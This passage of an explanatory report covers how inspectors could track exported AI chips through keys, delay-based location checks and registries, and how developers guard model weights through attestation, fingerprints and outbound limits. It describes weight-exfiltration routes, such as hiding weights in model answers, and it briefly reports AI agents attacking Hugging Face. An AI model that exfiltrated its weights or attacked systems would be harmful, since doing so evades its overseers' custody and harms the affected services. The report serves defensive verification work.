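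Ting-Wei Sun, the man accused of moving the labels, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, including one of obstructing justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The allegations against Liaw and the third man, who was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case, remain unproven.

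If the allegations are true, the case shows a risk in leaving the checks to manufacturers, because Liaw was a board member and senior vice-president of the company whose compliance team the scheme was meant to deceive.

The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes another alleged attempt to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China, this time through Thailand, and its *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* concerns four people accused of exporting Nvidia GPUs. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added the Singapore-based data centre company Megaspeed and six other companies in the region to its list of restricted firms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had faced allegations that it helped supply restricted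 chips to China. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office has cited reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. These figures don't show what share of exported chips ends up in China, because nobody has counted undetected diversions.

### A number outside and a key inside

A sticker with a serial number is not secure enough for a chip or a warhead container. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead recommends giving each chip a unique identifier secured by a private key or a physical unclonable function, the kind of circuit that Sandia used in its container seal.

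Recent AI chips already contain a private key like the one in that seal. The chip signs a challenge with this key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer recorded at the factory. The signed reply, called an attestation, can also cover the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it.

A dummy server has no genuine chip inside, so it can't produce the signature even if its labels are convincing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then confirming the result with an attestation from a chip that is switched on. In a warehouse full of boxed servers, inspectors would have to unpack some of them and connect them to power. This takes much longer than reading labels, but testing a few servers chosen at random should be enough to expose a warehouse that contains mostly dummies.

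The manufacturer registers each chip before the owner receives it, which is a considerable advantage over warhead custody. The factory record replaces warhead confirmation, as long as the inspectors trust the factory's owner.

### A registry that has to cope with repair and resale

The United States has no central register of advanced AI chips and their owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has licence applications and export filings, which show how many chips a company has bought over time but not how many are on site now. Only companies with a special authorisation for data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

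Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to create a central registry, which inspectors could compare with what they find on site. The registry would need updating whenever a chip changed hands, which happens often. Nvidia sells some chips directly to users and others to companies that build servers or to a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Under American law, Nvidia and the server builders must follow up warning signs, but they are not responsible for what happens after a reseller has sold the chips unless they know that the reseller plans to divert them. Foreign resellers remain bound by the export rules, but American officials may be unable to see their records without help from another government.

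Repairs create more traffic. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year, or roughly five chips. At the same rate, a registry of a million chips would have to record:

*1,000,000 × 0.0045 = 4,500 replacements a year, or about 12 a day*

A registered chip can legitimately disappear from its server when it is replaced, much as a warhead can leave storage for maintenance. An owner could report a working chip as broken and sell it. Inspectors could best protect against this by requiring owners to return the failed chip, as under the "keep the used parts" rule for seals.

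A complete registry would make any unregistered chip suspicious wherever inspectors found it, just as Fetter and Garwin's tags would make any untagged missile suspicious. But the registry would start with a large gap, because companies have already sold and resold many chips without registering them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages an audited registry under an agreement between the countries that make advanced chips. This would help track new chips, but countries would still have to find the old ones or wait for them to become obsolete.

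### Housings that react to entry

A tamper-evident housing would help inspectors trust that nobody had altered the chip behind the signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a more drastic version, an enclosure that, if broken, permanently disables the chip. The paper estimated in 2025 that such enclosures could be ready in one to five years, compared with one to three years for secure chip identities. Owners could add some designs to existing chips if they gave technicians temporary access.

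A data centre lacks some of the obstacles found in a warhead store. It contains no high explosive, so batteries and active sensors raise no comparable safety problem, and the server can supply electricity. However, technicians need to open servers to replace cables, fans and memory. A housing around the whole server would record many legitimate openings, while one around the chip alone would leave the rest of the server accessible.

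A false reject is also more expensive if the housing destroys the chip. If each housing had a one in 1,000 chance of reacting by mistake in a year, about 1,000 undamaged chips in every million would stop working each year, and their owners would demand compensation. A housing that only records the entry would let an inspector examine the chip before anyone wrote it off.

### What a ten-millisecond reply proves

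A key identifies a chip but says nothing about where it is. To find out, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. The delay limits the chip's distance, as in the Los Alamos test for cameras. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds:

*greatest possible distance = ½ × 300 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds = 1,500 km*

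Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be on Hainan or in mainland China. Bangkok is about 800 kilometres from the Chinese border, so the limit for a server there would be about 5 milliseconds.

The calculation usually overestimates the distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, cables don't follow straight lines, and the chip takes time to sign. Suppose a chip is 500 kilometres from the server, the cable between them is 650 kilometres long, and signing takes 1 millisecond:

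*reply time = 2 × 650 ÷ 200 + 1 = 7.5 milliseconds*

*greatest possible distance = ½ × 300 × 7.5 = 1,125 km*

The inspector can place the chip only within 1,125 kilometres of the server, more than twice its real distance. She could get a tighter limit by assuming the signal travelled through ordinary fibre, but then the result would depend on the owner's connection. A denser network of servers is a safer way to improve accuracy, because each server gives a circle and the chip has to be where all the circles overlap.

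A late reply is weak evidence of where the chip is, because network traffic or the owner can delay it. The inspector should repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only make the chip look further away.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That distance corresponds to a round-trip signal delay of about 0.2 milliseconds. This accuracy is more than enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but Singapore and the neighbouring part of Malaysia are less than 32 kilometres apart. For chips near a border, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests measuring delays through satellites, although chip owners would probably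 have to install antennas. It also warns that network measurements alone are not sufficient.

Delay checks would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and running the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The servers would have to be secure, because anyone who controlled one could falsify its measurements.

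A larger gap comes before the first measurement. A chip can respond only when it is installed and connected, so the check can't locate it during shipping and storage. In the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly went to China while their buyer was supposed to be storing them. A smuggled chip might also never connect to a landmark server. A missing response therefore has to count as an alarm, as with a missing "all OK" signal in a warhead store, and inspectors need a deadline by which every exported chip must first report. They would then have to deal with honest owners who miss the deadline because their chips are still in boxes, under repair or on a network with no outside connection.

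### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already offers a version of this check in its Fleet Intelligence software, which it introduced in 2025. The software was optional at first, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. A program on the server sends operating data to Nvidia. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, which relays a Reuters report, Nvidia combines attestations with network delays to estimate which country a chip is in.

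On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the requirement has no starting date.

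According to the same article, the software works on three generations of chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The evidence from Fleet Intelligence would be weaker for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, two of the models named in the Supermicro indictment.

A trial of more than 100,000 GPUs is substantial but covers a small part of the market. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped by then. The number of chips covered also doesn't measure how well the software detects smuggling, and none of these accounts reports a test in which someone tried to deceive it. Nvidia runs the service and earns money from the sales the service checks, so a government relying on the results should want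 an independent test.

Chip owners, conversely, worry that the software might reveal their business to Nvidia or the American government. Nvidia offers a commercial counterpart to equipment certification. Converge Digest reports that the company has published the code of the program that runs on the server, so operators can examine what it collects.

### Visits that the owner can't prepare for

The dummy servers passed as stored goods because visitors looked at boxes and labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and examine the stickers for signs of removal. Inspectors should also verify the identity of anyone who receives them. According to the indictment, one of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

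Video inspections would cost less than visits in person, but software that edits live video could fool the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald suggest making unscripted requests to staff and using several independent sensors, much like those proposed for warhead plants. They rate video as less effective than a visit in person.

Another proposal is to have owners send chips in for inspection, so that inspectors don't have to travel. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would confirm that the chips were genuine and return them. Someone could fly a chip back from a neighbouring country in that time, so the owner would have to use an established courier, which should record where it collected the parcel. BIS could lend replacement chips to limit disruption.

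This suits chips better than warheads because chips can be posted to an embassy. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing, 50 random requests would include at least one of them about 99.5% of the time. But BIS would need the registry before it could choose which chips to request, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. No such programme exists, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

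### The Chip Security Act

As of early December 2026, American law did not require location checks on exported chips. The main proposal to require them was the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure had a good chance of becoming law, but both houses still had to vote on it.

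The bill is less strict than the label "tracking law" suggests. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, so the department could comply without requiring any location measurements. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that these visits need not be unannounced, which gives an owner time to prepare. The Supermicro case supports that objection, since the accused allegedly set up their dummies before the inspectors came. The department could also waive some of the rules if it thought they would harm American competitiveness.

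In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's decision to require its own software for some customers makes it harder to argue that location checks are infeasible, but it doesn't show how well they withstand deliberate evasion.

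A bill that the Senate passed in May 2026 would give people who report smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. An employee who has seen someone relabel dummy servers may provide better evidence than any sensor.

### Chips that work where they stand

One missing warhead could matter to a treaty, whereas one missing chip is of little use for training a large model. Inspectors can therefore accept some losses and rely on samples. But small losses add up across a large market. If 1 per cent of the chips in a registry of a million disappeared, the missing 10,000 would be enough for a large training cluster. If 500 owners each lost 20, no single owner's figures would look alarming. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across all owners, which is another reason to keep a registry.

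The owners of AI chips are mostly companies, which can close, merge or use other companies to hide their ownership in ways that a state can't. The threat to cut off chip sales to a company that refuses an inspection is probably the strongest sanction a government has, because AI companies need new chips every few years. It works less well against a buyer set up only to resell one large order.

Export controls also give the inspecting side an unusual advantage, because an American company designs the chips, their keys and the location software. Under an agreement between the United States and China, however, each side would have chips that its own companies had designed, and neither would have much reason to trust a key from the other's factory. Authenticating equipment that the host supplies would then be as hard as it is in a warhead plant.

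The most important difference is that a chip has to run to be useful, unlike a warhead in sealed storage. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will still pass every serial number, seal and location check at the data centre. The Commerce Department issued a rule against some of this remote use in November 2026. To enforce it, officials need to know who the customers are and what they compute. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, but they expect these to be only moderately effective and fairly intrusive.

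## Tracking model weights after they have been attested

A registered chip in a known data centre can run any model its owner loads onto it. To find out which model it is running, an inspector has to identify the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. An agreement might allow a developer to offer only the version that passed a safety test, or require the developer to keep a dangerous model on its own machines.

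### What a first attestation establishes

An attestation can cover a file of weights as well as a chip's identity and firmware. A program loads the weights and calculates their digest inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the processor uses its built-in key to sign the digest together with a random number from the inspector, so the owner can't reuse an old report.

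The inspector also has to trust the program that calculated the digest, since its owner could have written it to report a false one. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes making this program open source and including the program's own digest in the signed report. The inspector can then read the code and check that the machine is running it unaltered.

If everything in the attestation matches, the verifier knows that a particular machine loaded a file with a particular digest at about the time she asked. She still doesn't know what the model can do, because a digest only identifies a file. Imamura proposes testing the weights inside a trusted environment and signing the scores together with the digest, but the prototype only scanned Python code. A developer could also run many tests and show only the favourable results.

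The signature is also worthless if someone else has the key. Imamura cites the TEE.fail attack, which extracts signing keys from current processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so Imamura wants a neutral third party to run the machines that issue certificates. Under a treaty, the host would probably own the data centre and have years of access, so the inspector would need a tamper-evident housing as well as a signature.

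### Copies and edits

A warhead can be in only one place, so inspectors can account for it by checking that the seal on its container is intact. Anyone who can read a file of model weights can copy it without changing the original. A machine could therefore keep attesting to the correct digest while a stolen copy ran elsewhere.

Because weights can be copied, they also lack the usual remedy for a broken chain of custody. When inspectors find a cracked seal, they can measure the warhead again and restart the chain. After a suspected leak of weights, recalculating the digest shows only that the developer still has the file, not whether someone else has a copy. Erasing one copy also doesn't prove that a developer has given up a model, because it may have kept others.

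Digests help if inspectors find an exact copy on a machine that shouldn't have it. But a thief can avoid a match with almost no effort, because changing one number among a trillion gives a completely different digest and has no noticeable effect on the model. Honest developers cause mismatches too, because they often retrain a model to correct its behaviour or quantise it (store each number less precisely to save memory).

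### Theft and substitution

Custody of weights can have two aims, preventing theft and proving which model is in use. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, counts both the unauthorised removal of weights and their malicious modification as critical safety incidents. Someone can copy the weights without affecting the developer's service, or retrain the running model without removing any weights.

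The available methods serve these aims differently:

| Method | Shows which model is in use? | Protects against theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attestation | Yes, on machines that report | No |
| Signed log of changes | Links an edited version to the original | No |
| Fingerprint | Shows which model it descends from | May identify a stolen copy later |
| Custody of machines and network links | Only indirectly | Yes, by slowing or exposing it |

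### Checking a model while it runs

Repeated attestation takes the least computation when the machine calculates the digest once, at startup, and includes it in every later signed statement. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses this method, which relies on the trusted environment to keep the weights in memory unchanged after the digest is calculated.

*AttestLLM* (2025), a system for models that run on users' own devices, checks the weights again during use. After a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words), a protected timer triggers a check of a few randomly chosen layers. If no reply arrives in time, the system stops the model. A missing signal was also treated as an alarm in the storage magazine at Pantex.

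Checking only some layers saves time, and repetition makes up for much of what each check misses. Suppose a model has 32 layers, someone has altered one, and each check covers four. The chance that 20 checks all miss the altered layer is:

*(28/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.07*

This assumes that the alteration stays in place and that a check always recognises it.

An inspector may also want evidence that the approved model produced a particular answer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a signed statement that links the model's digest, its test result, the user's prompt and the response. Alternatively, she can run the same prompt on a trusted machine with a copy of the approved weights and compare the answers. This method doesn't require a trustworthy chip in the host's building.

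Even an honest response may not match the trusted re-run exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can decide which one the model picks. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) examined 250 honest responses from each of four models. Depending on the model, between 41.2 and 87.2 per cent of the responses contained at least one token that differed from the trusted re-run, so an inspector who required an exact match would have rejected them.

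Only 0.40 to 1.75 per cent of tokens differed, and most differences occurred where two tokens were nearly tied. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore treat a difference as more suspicious when the choice wasn't close, and add up the evidence over many responses. They designed the method to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent. It raised none in 1,000 simulated runs of 250 honest responses for each model, although they created these runs by resampling a much smaller set. The guarantee no longer holds if the prompts, the model or the serving software change, so every update may require recalibration.

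Anthropic has tried something similar on its own service because, according to its *Previous goals*, sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve their own ends. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype to check whether its production system's outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also reported that it had begun signing all token traffic inside its systems, which exposed one very rare, harmless fault. The company published no error rates or results of outside tests.

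### A signed history of changes

If a developer edits its model legitimately, a log can connect the new digest to the old one. Suppose inspectors tested a model with the digest A41C, shortened here to four characters. The developer retrains it to refuse more requests, which changes the digest to 9E07, and then quantises it, which changes the digest to 52BB. Each log entry works like an entry in a warhead's passport, but also contains the digests before and after the change. An inspector who finds 52BB on a server can follow the log back to the model that inspectors tested.

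A developer that writes its own entries could remove a model's safeguards and record the change as "quantised". *Attestable Audits* avoids this by having the trusted environment do the quantising. The environment then signs a statement that the file with the second digest is a quantised version of the file with the first. The same approach would be harder for retraining, which may involve many chips. Even a truthful entry for retraining doesn't show how the model's behaviour changed, so inspectors would have to repeat the safety test.

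Old entries can also become invalid. Imamura notes that if a manufacturer finds a flaw in its processors and revokes the affected version, certificates issued under that version no longer pass verification and the owner has to repeat the computation. To repeat it for a log of weights, the developer would have to keep every earlier version of the weights, and each stored version is another file that could be stolen.

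By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage or manipulated training. For an inspector, these records would have the same weakness as a host's own warhead register, because the party being inspected would keep them.

### Fingerprints that survive retraining

A fingerprint is a feature of a model that its edited descendants inherit. Unlike a watermark, which the developer adds, it needs no preparation. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), watermarks may affect a model's performance and can't protect models that are already public.

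Some fingerprints are computed from the weights themselves. *SELF* (2025) uses the weights' singular values and eigenvalues, which are mathematical properties, and measures the distance between two models' fingerprints. It reports that the open model Llama2-7B, after retraining heavy enough to reduce its performance significantly, was still at a distance below 17 from the original. This number is meaningful only when compared with the distances between unrelated models, so inspectors would need a threshold, as they do for reflective particle tags.

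Other methods examine a model's internal activity as it processes text. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* follows this activity from layer to layer and reports that edited models stay close to the path of their source, while different model families take distinct paths. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal pattern associated with refusing a request. This method identified the origin of 76 derived models with high accuracy, and the pattern survived retraining, quantisation and merging with other models. The pattern was weaker after changes intended to break the model's safeguards, which are among the edits inspectors would most want to trace.

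Both kinds require access to the suspect model's weights or internal activity, which a thief won't provide. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead search for prompts that make a model consistently prefer certain tokens, then check whether a suspect model shares those preferences. They tested this on five base models and about 700 retrained or quantised variants, and report a high detection rate with a false positive rate near zero.

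"Near zero" may not be low enough for a wide search. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 public models, of which five descend from a stolen one. If the test recognises 95 per cent of descendants and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, the chance that a flagged model is really a descendant is:

*(5 × 0.95) ÷ (5 × 0.95 + 9,995 × 0.001) ≈ 0.32*

Like an alarm from a single seal, this justifies a closer look but not an accusation. Inspectors would also never test a stolen model if the thief kept it private.

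A fingerprint's main strength is that it survives retraining, but this makes it less useful for proving which model is in use. It will match both the approved model and a version that someone has retrained to remove its safeguards. The digest shows that the model has changed and the fingerprint shows that it is still from the same family, but neither shows whether the change was harmless.

### Twelve days for a terabyte

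Because inspectors can't seal every possible copy, guarding the machines that hold the weights and the links out of the building is a better defence against theft. The size of the file helps. If a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights) and each takes up one byte, a link limited to one megabyte a second delays a thief considerably:

*1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte*

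*1 terabyte ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 12 days*

A thief could shorten this by compressing the file. Ordinary compression, which loses nothing, saves comparatively little because trained weights look almost random. Quantising the model saves more:

| Storage per parameter | Size of file | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| 1 byte | 1 terabyte | 12 days |
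| Half a byte | 500 gigabytes | 6 days |
| A quarter of a byte | 250 gigabytes | 3 days |

The coarser versions perform worse, but a thief may accept that, so the developer has to base its limit on the smallest copy worth stealing rather than on the size of its own file. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on all links. If 100 servers could each send a megabyte a second, the one-terabyte file could leave in under three hours.

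Slowing the theft of model weights is useful only if somebody notices in time or the model becomes outdated before the thief has all of it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks over days or weeks that a response team might stop, and leaks over months or years that may no longer be worth completing.

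A service that answers customers can't fully close its outbound link, so someone who has taken over a server could hide the model's weights in the answers. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that extracting a one-terabyte model this way could take about one day if the service sends out about a terabyte a day. Comparing the answers with a trusted re-run would extend that to more than 200 days, based on a test with a much smaller model.

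Later results from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues are a reason for caution about that figure. When they set the earlier detector to raise an alarm at a single suspicious token, it flagged nearly every run of honest responses. Their own method avoided this but failed to detect some slow leaks within 250 responses. They conclude that such checks could sufficiently slow the theft of a large file but wouldn't stop a small secret, such as a password, from leaking.

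### What developers report

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound data, which it called experimental. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. Employees who need access to the weights must also use a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. These protections were not meant to stop state attackers who target the company specifically, or insiders who already have access to the weights.

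Disconnecting the machines from outside networks would be stricter. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had mostly studied the loss of productivity and had paid less attention to physical security. That leaves a gap, because someone could carry out a terabyte of data on a pocket-sized drive.

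OpenAI tightened its networks after its AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls designed so that breaking into one part of the system isn't enough to open a route to the internet. The controls are mainly meant to contain the models, but they should also hinder thieves. The trade publication SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was also paying particular attention to encrypting the weights of Astra, its most capable model at the time. Neither company has published its outbound limit, so outsiders can't repeat the 12-day calculation for a real model.

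Keeping model weights in custody doesn't prevent unauthorised use of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for Anthropic's models. Nobody took any weights, but for about two weeks the key gave the contractors access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

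These developers are protecting their own property from outsiders, as in domestic security. Under a treaty, the developer or its government might be the suspect, and the suspect would control the outbound limits, the access rules and the logs. Inspectors would have to do their own monitoring of the links, and even then they couldn't rule out a copy taken before they arrived.

They could still look for the chips needed to run a copy. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13. This makes chip custody a much weaker check on running a stolen model than on training a new one, which can take thousands of chips. In a registry of a million chips, owners would replace about 13 a day.
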